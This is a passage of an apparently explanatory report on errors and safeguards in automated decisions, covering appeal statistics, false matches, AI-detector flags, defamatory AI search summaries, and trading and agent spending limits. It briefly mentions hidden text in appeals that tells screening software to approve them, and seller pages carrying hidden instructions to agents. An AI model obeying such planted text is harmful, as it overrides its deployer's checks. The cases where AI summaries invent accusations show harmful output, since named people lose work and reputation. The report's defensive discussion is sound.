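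The later figure of 67% covers only the six largest insurers and non-urgent requests, whereas the 2024 figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers, so the difference does not show that appeals became less successful in 2025. Insurers also don't have to include the number of appeals in the new reports, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

Some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. In the Dutch authority's April 2026 survey, nearly two in five people did not know about their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). But most did know, so lack of awareness probably isn't the only reason so few people challenge decisions. KFF points out that appeals can be complicated and time-consuming for patients and their doctors.

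People may also have trouble getting the data they need to tell whether they have grounds for an appeal. The Dutch authority received more than 13,500 privacy complaints and tips in 2025. Most were about organisations that were not open about the data they held or refused to delete it, according to DutchNews' *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026).

A deployer can make it easier to appeal by including in the refusal letter a link to a form with the case details already filled in. It can also let people appeal by phone, and ask them only for documents it doesn't already have.

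### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose a deployer refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and 80 win. The overturn rate is 80%, but this does not mean 80% of the refusals were wrong, because nobody has reviewed the other 900.

If the appeals were decided correctly, at least 80 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong. The other 900 were not appealed and could all have been right or all wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

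Only a random check of the 900 can narrow that range. Suppose staff fully investigate 150 of them and find 15 were wrong. That suggests about 90 wrong refusals among the 900, or 170 in all. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between about 140 and 220. The deployer should reverse the 15 wrong refusals it found, even though those people never appealed.

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the overturn rate among appeals is higher than the error rate across all decisions. But the people hurt most by a wrong refusal may be too ill or too busy to appeal, in which case the appeal figures omit them.

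A lower overturn rate can be a sign of progress. If 100 people appeal and 80 win, the overturn rate is 80%. A simpler form might lead 400 people to appeal, of whom 200 win. The rate would fall to 50%, but the deployer would correct 200 wrong refusals instead of 80. Managers should therefore not set a target for the overturn rate, which staff could also lower by rejecting good appeals.

The same arithmetic applies to Medicare Advantage. In 2024, patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 denials, and insurers at least partly reversed about 380,000. If the appeal results were right, between 9% and 98% of all denials were at least partly wrong. Patients or their doctors appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, so its 51% overturn rate is almost no evidence about the rest. The 90% error rate alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit has the same weakness.

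Some appeals succeed even though the insurer made no avoidable mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document needed to justify the treatment. In such cases, the patient was still entitled to the care, but the remedy is a clearer request form, not better software. Deployers should record whether each successful appeal involved wrong data, a misapplied rule or new evidence.

### Europe's dispute bodies for online platforms

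Losing a social media account can cut off a person's income and their contact with customers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to the platform. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users contested this way. Platforms use both software and people to moderate content, so this rate doesn't measure automated decisions alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body, usually for free.

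Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, and each took 65 days on average. Users' success rate depends heavily on which cases are counted.

| Decisions counted | Share in the user's favour |
|---|---|
| All decisions, including defaults | 88% |
| Cases where it reviewed the content | 59% |
| Reviewed cases about removed content | 52% |
| Reviewed account suspensions | 35% |

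The 88% is so high because 7,378 of the decisions were defaults, made when the platform did not supply the content. This affected account suspensions most. Users submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but the centre could review the content in fewer than 150 (under 3%), so the 35% may not be typical of suspensions.

Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to carry out their decisions. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracked whether platforms ended up handling content as it recommended. TikTok did so in almost 90% of cases and Meta in only about 13%, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Some of them work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success. Even so, the figures show that a favourable decision may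 achieve little if the platform can ignore it.

User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider before the case goes any further. Platforms changed their decisions at this point in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share varied from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. A bank or benefits agency could similarly have a person read the customer's explanation before a formal appeal begins.

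### Appeals written and answered by AI

AI can help people who would otherwise give up because they find it hard to write a formal letter. It can also invent facts or rules, and it makes it easier for dishonest people to appeal.

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about the volume of complaints and disputes. PPC Land reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned in July 2026 that complaints driven partly by AI were stretching authorities. Complaints to the Dutch authority rose 75% in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many people used AI to write them. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. It had also started covering account suspensions and more platforms, and it credited user groups for the record month.

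None of these figures shows whether AI-written appeals succeed more often. A deployer could find out by asking people whether they had help from AI, promising that the answer won't affect their case, and comparing the two groups' success rates.

More appeals mean more work, but they may also correct more mistakes. If people had appealed twice as many Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, insurers would have handled about 940,000 appeals. If even half of the extra appeals had succeeded, insurers would have at least partly approved about 235,000 more requests. An insurer that finds this too expensive can reduce appeals by making fewer wrong denials.

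Deployers can also use AI to answer appeals. Large platforms have a strong incentive to do so, because one minute of human review for each of the 165 million contested moderation decisions would take 2.75 million hours. But software that misread the original case may make the same mistake on appeal. The Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) contains a written question from January 2026 about how the Commission enforces that ban.

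Software can reasonably sort appeals, request missing documents and grant clear cases, while a person decides every rejection. If the software grants 120 of 300 appeals a week, staff have 180 left to read. They should also decide a random sample of the 120 without seeing the software's answer, to check that it isn't granting appeals that should be rejected.

The deployer should judge an appeal by its evidence, not by how well it is written. AI can produce a convincing letter from an employer who doesn't exist, so staff should confirm important documents with whoever issued them. An appeal could also contain hidden text that instructs the deployer's software to approve it, so staff should test the software with fake appeals like this before relying on it.

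## Recommendations that damage a person's name

An appeal can restore a stopped benefit, but it cannot make people forget an accusation. A recommendation that accuses someone starts to cause harm as soon as an outsider sees it, often before the accused person knows it exists.

Accusations also become more certain as people pass them on, even when nobody lies or learns anything new. Software might report that a customer's name loosely resembles one on a list of terrorists. A clerk reads this as "on the terrorist list" and tells the customer so in front of their family.

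### Terrorist alerts based on a name

This happened to Sergio Ramirez at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, in 2011. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021), the dealership refused to sell him a car on credit and told him he was on a government "terrorist list". The Federalist Society's summary of the case notes that his wife bought the car in her name only.

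The alert came from TransUnion, one of the three big US credit agencies. Its software compared customers' first and last names, but not their dates of birth, with a US Treasury list of people American companies may not do business with, including terrorists and drug traffickers. The alert described Ramirez as a "potential match", but the dealership treated the match as confirmed.

TransUnion already knew about the problem, because a federal appeals court had ruled against it over the same product in 2010. In that case, TransUnion had matched the plaintiff, Sandra Cortez, to a woman on the list who was more than 25 years younger.

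Simple arithmetic shows why a name is not enough. Let k be the chance that the listed person is among the agency's customers at all, n the number of other customers with the same name, and m the share of them who also match on the other details compared. Then, approximately:

chance that a match is right = k ÷ (k + n × m)

Suppose 500 other customers share the listed person's name, their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, and one in 20 of them was born in the same place as that person.

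| Details that match | Other customers who would match | Chance it is right if the listed person is certainly a customer | Chance it is right if there is a 1% chance that they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 500 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Name and year of birth | 10 | 9% | 0.1% |
| Name and full date of birth | 0.03 | 97% | 27% |
| Name, full date and place of birth | 0.001 | 99.9% | 88% |

The last column is more realistic when the list names a foreign terrorist and the applicant wants a car loan in America. In that column, even a match that includes the full date of birth is more likely to be wrong than right. It is therefore reasonable to require at least a matching name and full date of birth before staff see an alert, and a third matching detail before they tell anyone outside the agency. If the list gives no date of birth, the agency can ask for identity documents. This may delay a sale by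 a day, but the company still avoids a prohibited trade with a listed person.

#### Who could recover

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. A jury awarded each of them more than $7,000, or about $60 million in all, and an appeals court cut the total to $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned that award by five votes to four, holding that only people who had suffered a concrete harm could claim damages in federal court.

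That left 1,853 people, including Ramirez, on the claim that TransUnion had failed to ensure its files were accurate. According to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent these people's reports to businesses during a seven-month period. The other 6,332 had alerts in their files but no proof that anyone outside TransUnion had read them. The majority compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a drawer.

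The dissenting judges thought it obvious that a letter linking someone to a terrorist list harms the person who opens it. Ramirez's lawyers argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of the other reports at other times, but the majority wanted proof for each person. Such proof is hard for claimants to get because the agency is best placed to record who received what.

TransUnion had also argued that "potential match" was literally true. The majority rejected this argument because being called a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being called a terrorist. Careful wording helps the recipient judge an alert, but it doesn't justify sending a poor one.

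### Face matches in Rite Aid's shops

An alert seen only by a company's own staff can still damage someone's name. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to find suspected shoplifters, according to the US consumer regulator, the FTC. The system compared shoppers' faces with a watchlist and alerted staff when it found a match. Employees then followed people around the shop, searched them, told them to leave or called the police, often in front of other customers.

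The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid describes thousands of false facial recognition matches. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* describes one case in which an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, staff called the police about a Black woman before noticing that the watchlist picture showed what they called "a white lady with blonde hair".

The system's failure was visible in its alert data. In one five-day period, it produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in more than 130 shops from New York to Seattle, CBS News reports. Nobody could have been in all those places in that time, so a rule that blocked alerts for one person in two distant cities within an hour would have exposed the fault on the first day.

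The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false matches or what staff did about them, and that it failed to keep low-quality pictures off the watchlist and to train employees properly. A later version of the system let staff report a "bad match", but the company did not make sure they did. The privacy group EPIC adds in *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition* that Rite Aid used the technology disproportionately in areas where white residents were not the largest group. The errors therefore fell more heavily on some communities, regardless of how accurate the software was for each.

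Even with better software, most alerts could still have been false. Suppose a shop has 2,000 visitors a day, the system wrongly matches one in 1,000, and one person on the watchlist comes in each week. The shop will get about 14 false alerts a week and at most one correct one. An alert that unreliable could not justify a search, but it might justify a member of staff walking over to offer help, because bystanders would not learn from this that the person had been flagged.

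In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The company disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops, which it had ended more than three years earlier. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so the order is now mainly useful as a list of what the regulator expects from other retailers.

### Students accused of using AI

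AI-writing detectors estimate whether software wrote a text. They usually give a teacher only a percentage, while a face match at least gives staff two pictures to compare.

In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off the AI-writing detector made by Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, nearly all of them written by humans, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. At the 1% false-positive rate that Turnitin claimed, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 papers.

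The risk to each student also grows with each essay. If a student writes 40 essays for a degree, and each has a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. This assumes that errors are random, but in practice detectors may repeatedly flag the same students. In 2023 Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61% as AI-written. Detectors have since improved. Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the best commercial detector they tested rarely flagged human writing. But even a rate of 0.1% would have produced 75 false flags at Vanderbilt.

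ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation, including every case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

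A quarter of 6,000 cases would be 1,500 dismissals, or fewer if the total was lower, as the university says. Some dismissals came late. One nursing student told ABC News that it took six months to clear her, during which her transcript said "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs. An employer could easily assume something worse than an unproven suspicion.

The university had no rule against opening a case on a score alone. A plagiarism checker shows the passage a student may have copied, so both sides can compare the texts. A detector's percentage gives the student no specific evidence to respond to, and the university asked some students to prove their innocence with their notes and internet search histories. A teacher could first ask the student to explain the essay, and look at earlier drafts if the student offers them. Nothing about the case should appear on a transcript unless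 these steps produce independent evidence.

### Parents reported for medical photographs

Some accusations are so serious that a company cannot safely ask the suspect first. Technology companies find known images of child sexual abuse by comparing digital fingerprints, a method that rarely makes mistakes. To find new images, some also use software that classifies pictures by what they show but cannot determine why someone took them.

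In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infection because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the pictures, as *The New York Times* reported in August 2022. Google closed his account and reported him, and he lost his email, contacts, photographs and phone number. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime. Google refused to restore the account even after he sent it the police report.

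Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. Most of those decisions may well have been right, and the material is serious enough to justify acting fast. But if one in 1,000 was wrong, Google wrongly linked about 270 people to child abuse that year.

Human review before the report might not have prevented this, because a reviewer who sees only the picture has the same evidence as the software. US law also requires companies to report apparent child abuse material, so a company can't wait for a parent's explanation. But it can note any sign of a medical purpose in its report, and it can reopen the account once the police have cleared the user, which Google did not do in the San Francisco case.

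The problem has continued on other platforms. In 2025 the BBC reported that Meta had banned Instagram users it accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and had restored several accounts after journalists asked about them. European users can take their case to an independent dispute body, but these bodies have rarely been able to see the content that led to a suspension.

### False statements in search summaries

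Chatbots and search summaries can produce an accusation that no person has made and no database contains. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer that no government body had ever sued, noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading a claim in Google's search results that the firm had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*.

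Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. It alleges in its complaint that AI Overviews, Google's generated summaries above search results, made claims that did not appear in the sources they cited. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the example of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the summary was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The 2024 figure alone equals about 165 contracts of that size, so the firm will need much more than a few examples to prove that loss.

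In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had asked too late to move it. That ruling did not address whether Google was liable.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost work in a similar way. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with a Google AI Overview and cancelled a concert. According to CKOM, a Canadian radio station, the summary said that he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child over the internet. The First Nation later apologised publicly. MacIsaac sued Google for C$1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the case with a notice filed on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), before any court had ruled on his claim.

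Some of these errors confuse one person or company with another, as TransUnion's alerts did. Two Munich publishers found an AI Overview that linked them to subscription scams, and said it had mixed in information about unrelated companies. James Keene, whose time as an undercover informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although Wikipedia did not say this. Larry Hall, the man he informed on, is serving a life sentence, so the software may have attributed Hall's sentence to Keene.

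The missing control is a check on each sentence that accuses a named person or firm. The operator can test whether the cited source makes the accusation and whether the source is about the same person or firm. If a sentence fails either test, the service can show the links without a summary. The first test would have caught the errors that Wolf River and Keene describe, and the second would have caught those in Munich. Automated versions of both tests will miss some errors, so the operator would also need staff to check a random sample of the summaries that pass.

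### Who should answer for a generated falsehood

The law on such statements is new and unsettled. The table gives the latest known step in six disputes.

| Case | Place | Latest step | Has a court decided who was right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Georgia | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Yes, for the company |
| Wolf River v. Google | Minnesota | Returned to state court, January 2026 | No |
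| Two publishers v. Google | Munich | Injunction against Google, May 2026; Google said it would appeal | Yes, mostly for the publishers, but not finally |
| Starbuck v. Google | Delaware | Judge refused to dismiss the case, July 2026 | No |
| MacIsaac v. Google | Ontario | Claimant ended the case, July 2026 | No |
| Keene v. Google | Illinois | Part allowed to proceed, September 2026; amended complaint, October | No |

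None of the five North American cases has so far produced an award of damages.

#### Disclaimers

The companies argue that they warn users about mistakes, so no reasonable reader takes a generated statement as fact. Google made this argument to a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Google* (2026). The argument worked for OpenAI in Georgia, where ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was being sued for embezzlement. The journalist had seen the warnings and did not believe the claim.

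Claimants reply that people do believe these statements. The customer who gave up a $150,000 contract and the First Nation that cancelled a concert are better evidence of how readers react than the wording of a disclaimer. The Munich court also rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. Connor, writing for the German broadcaster DW, quotes the court's view that the overview was "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content".

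In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge left the question open (Adams, 2026). She declined to rely on disclaimers that were not in evidence, because she could not tell what they said or who had seen them. She also noted that the Georgia court had ruled only after both sides exchanged evidence. An operator that wants to rely on a warning therefore needs records of where it appeared and, ideally, tests showing that readers understood it.

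#### No intent

Under US law, a public figure suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. When the publisher is a company, the claimant must prove this about the people responsible for the publication. AI companies sued over their systems' output say that nobody there wrote the statement or knew what it would say. Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence that anyone there could have known the output would probably be false.

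Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has tried to show that Google had been warned that its chatbot was spreading falsehoods about him. He first complained publicly in December 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 statements made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and a made-up criminal conviction. Google does not argue that the statements were true.

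Adams held that these warnings could support a finding of malice, but Starbuck has not yet proved anything. At this stage, Delaware courts require only that a claim be possible, and Adams had not seen the letters, so she did not know which statements they identified. Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weak. He cites statements in which Google's software "admitted" that it gave false statements to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against him, but software that invents criminal records can also invent user counts and motives. Adams let those allegations stand because she could not rule them out without evidence.

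Private claimants in the United States usually have an easier task because they generally need to prove only carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, describes Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because the firm appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost sales. A German court can order a company to stop publishing a falsehood without finding the company at fault.

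#### Whose words they are

Search engine companies have traditionally argued that they only point to what others have written. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for other people's content. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion about the Starbuck case, legal scholars explain why Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content its own AI generates. When Google asked the court to dismiss that case, it assumed for the sake of argument that an AI output can be defamatory.

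The Munich court took a similar view under European law (LG München I, 2026). It treated an AI Overview as Google's own content, so Google was directly liable and could not use the protections for hosts and search engines. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. That theory might not become the general rule, even in Germany. A Berlin court ruled in another such case days later. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the two courts took different approaches, although both considered whether the output counts as the provider's own statement.

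#### Prompt correction

Google also argued in Munich that it had to act only once someone told it about an obvious violation, and that the disputed text had since disappeared. The dates in the judgment weaken that defence. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, also by email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

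The court reasoned that Google could have checked its summary against the sources without contacting anyone, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. It ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Generated text is also harder to correct than a newspaper article. An editor can fix an article once, but the software writes a new summary for each search and may repeat the accusation in different words. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene's amended complaint alleges that false statements about him kept appearing until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them.

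Google told DW that the "vast majority" of its overviews are accurate, but even a low error rate can harm many people. If a service writes a million summaries a day about named people and 0.1% of them contain a false accusation, that is 1,000 summaries a day. A reasonable argument against making a company pay for errors it could not have foreseen is that fear of lawsuits could lead it to withhold useful information about everyone. That argument is much weaker when the cited source contradicts the summary, or when the company has already received a complaint.

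### Sending an accusation and taking it back

These cases suggest a sequence of steps for anyone whose software can flag people as suspects. The deployer first sets the minimum match, as in the table for the terrorist list, and blocks every alert below it. A person then looks for evidence that the software did not use. The deployer tells outsiders about the suspicion only after that check. If the law requires an immediate report, or someone is in danger, the deployer should note in the report that nobody has yet confirmed the suspicion.

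The wording should state what matched, what nobody has checked, and what the recipient may do. For an alert to a bank's own compliance team, that could be:

> This match is unconfirmed. The customer's name and date of birth match an entry on the sanctions list, but we have not compared the place of birth. About one in four matches like this is correct. Please ask for a passport, and do not tell anyone outside the team.

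The deployer should test whether readers remember that the alert was uncertain. It could show the alert to 40 employees and ask them the next day what it said. If 26 of them answer that the customer "is on the list", the wording has failed for 65% of readers.

Every disclosure needs a log entry with the recipient, the date and the exact words. TransUnion eventually removed the alert from Ramirez's future reports, but that could not correct what a dealer had already read in an old one. When an accusation turns out to be wrong, everyone in the log should get a retraction that says so plainly, since "we have updated our records" could refer to any change.

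Recipients of an accusation may have repeated it to others whom the deployer can't identify. If a bank sent an accusation to 12 firms and each told two more, 36 firms have heard it, and a retraction sent to the first 12 reaches only a third of them. The bank should ask those 12 to pass the retraction on and confirm when they have. If nine do, the retraction reaches 30 of the 36, and staff can telephone the three that haven't confirmed.

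The operator of a search service may not know who read a false summary, but it usually knows which searches produced the summary and for how long. If the affected person agrees, the operator can show a correction on the same searches for at least as long. Some people will not want a correction shown, because a notice that someone is not a sex offender can suggest the idea to readers who never saw the original summary. They may prefer a signed statement from the company that they can show to a client, an employer or a concert promoter.

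## Limits for systems that trade, set prices and buy

A bank can have a member of staff check an accusation before making it, but nobody can check each trade in advance when software makes a thousand a second. Approval can also fail for slower systems if they take many small steps that each look harmless.

The sign-off formula is little help here because it weighs one case at a time. A £49 purchase that is probably fine isn't worth a review, and that is as true of the two-hundredth as of the first. The deployer has to limit the whole run of actions before the system starts:

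- **Size:** the most that one order, payment or price change can be.
- **Rate:** how many actions the system may take in a second, an hour or a day.
- **Total exposure:** everything the system has spent or holds, plus orders that are still open.
- **Counterparties:** whom the system may trade with or pay.

Separate software should check every action against these limits and halt the system when it reaches one. A person then decides whether to restart it.

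### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 in detail.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight did not require a second person to check. The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new code reused the flag that once switched Power Peg on. Orders with that flag therefore started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept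 sending smaller orders long after it had filled the originals.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Senior staff then saw a large position building up, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers tried to fix the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

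In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million. The fault also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Human approval could not have stopped this. The router averaged almost 90,000 trades a minute, so checking each for ten seconds would have taken nearly 15,000 people. Some automatic limits would also have failed.

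| Limit | Would it have stopped the router? |
|---|---|
| Size of each order | Probably not; the average trade was only about 100 shares |
| Price range | No; Knight had one, but it did not cover these orders |
| Shares sent out compared with shares ordered | Yes, as soon as the router overfilled the first order |
| Number of orders a minute | Probably, but a busy router needs a high limit |
| Total exposure | Yes, within seconds |
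| Approved counterparties | No; the orders went to legitimate exchanges |

Knight had already set a suitable exposure limit, a $2 million cap on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to the router. At the average rate the position grew, it would have passed $2 million in about a second. If trading had stopped there and Knight had lost the same proportion of $2 million as it did of the full $6.65 billion, it would have lost about $140,000, plus any losses on orders already sent.

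Knight had missed an earlier chance to fix this. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system that had failed but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

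### What US and EU rules require before a trade

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight failed. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders outside set price or size ranges. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

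When Knight reviewed its controls, its staff mostly listed them and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the SEC found that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied. An auditor can avoid the staff's mistake by starting from a failure, such as a router that repeats every order forever, and asking which control would stop it.

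EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires algorithmic trading firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. They also need a throttle that switches off a strategy after it has repeated itself a set number of times, until a designated person turns it back on. Firms must be able to cancel all their open orders at once, and their monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. Staff may release a blocked order only in exceptional cases, after the risk team has checked it.

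The throttle is meant to catch faults like Knight's, in which each action looks normal but is wrongly repeated. However, a limit that is too tight will stop a sound system on a busy day, and may leave a trader holding shares that it was about to sell. A firm can test a proposed limit on the past year's orders and count the false alarms before adopting it. It should also decide in advance whether staff may still sell while the system is stopped.

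### RealPage's rent recommendations

Having a person approve each recommendation can also fail when there is plenty of time to think. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it under competition law, and they later added six large property managers as defendants.

The complaint against RealPage, printed in the Federal Register (2025), alleged that its software made price recommendations easy to accept and "more difficult and time-consuming" to decline, because staff could accept prices in bulk but had to write a business reason for overriding one. It also alleged that RealPage pushed clients to turn on auto-accept and that its pricing advisers worked to get more recommendations accepted.

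Small differences in effort between accepting and rejecting a price add up. Suppose a manager can accept 40 prices in one minute, but each rejection takes five minutes. If ten of the prices look too high, the manager needs another 50 minutes to reject them, perhaps every day.

RealPage replied that its customers "always have total discretion to accept or reject pricing recommendations" and regularly use it. It also said it never punished them for declining, Multifamily Dive reports. Landlords can formally have complete discretion and still use it less because rejecting a recommendation is slow. A trial could test this by giving some managers a screen on which accepting and rejecting take the same effort, then comparing how often they and other managers reject recommendations.

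According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords fed confidential data on leases, renewals and occupancy into software that used it to recommend rents to their competitors. The department argued that this aligned rents that landlords should have set independently. It also alleged that the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data, but could go above the matching ceiling. Even a manager who carefully checked every rent could not have seen the main alleged problem, because each rent might look reasonable and the harm came from many landlords following the same model.

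The settlement therefore limits the data and the design of the software as well as protecting the right to refuse. The proposed judgment, which the Justice Department (2025) filed in November 2025, has these main terms:

- RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions. Data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases.
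- Each landlord must set its own limits for auto-accept, including the largest rise or fall.
- Limits on recommended price changes must be the same in both directions.
- RealPage may not obstruct rejections or reward anyone for accepting a price.
- A monitor, who can inspect the code, will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months.

RealPage paid no damages to the Justice Department and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025). A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Law360's case page, *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc* (2024). The judgment lasts seven years, to about May 2033, but the department can end it after four years if it considers the judgment no longer necessary.

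The cases against landlords have taken longer. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed settlement, filed on 6 July, with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes. Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords, and a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a 15 October filing described in Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). None of these settlements decided whether RealPage broke the law.

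Landlords who use auto-accept should also cap the total change over a longer period. If the software may raise an asking rent by up to 2% a week, ten 2% increases in a row would take it from $2,000 to about $2,438, even though each one is within the limit.

### Agents that spend money

AI agents choose what to buy as they go along, so nobody can list their actions in advance. US bank guidance on model risk does not cover these agents, so a bank that offers one has to set the agent's limits itself.

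Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing down what an agent may do and having separate software enforce those limits, with checkpoints where the agent waits for a person. They have built a prototype of the main parts. The advantage is that enforcement does not rely on the agent's restraint. An agent told to spend no more than £500 may misread the instruction or follow a hidden one on a seller's page, but a payment service that enforces the limit will still refuse any payment that would exceed it.

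#### Signed mandates and limited tokens

Payment companies have begun to build such limits into the payment itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. The signature makes any later change to the terms detectable.

If the user is present, the agent fills a basket, the seller confirms the contents and price, and the user signs that exact basket before paying. If the user will be away, they sign an instruction in advance, such as "buy two concert tickets for up to £80 each when they go on sale". The agent may then buy without the user if the purchase meets those conditions.

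The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the same month, limits how an agent can pay. After the user confirms a purchase, the agent gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google announced Verifiable Intent, which links the user's identity, instructions and purchase in a single record for use in disputes.

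These methods are good at proving what the user agreed to, but they can't ensure that the agreement is sensible. A mandate for "running shoes under £100" allows the agent to buy the wrong size, and a mandate for any purchase under £50 allows unlimited purchases if it sets no limit on total spending.

#### When people approve everything

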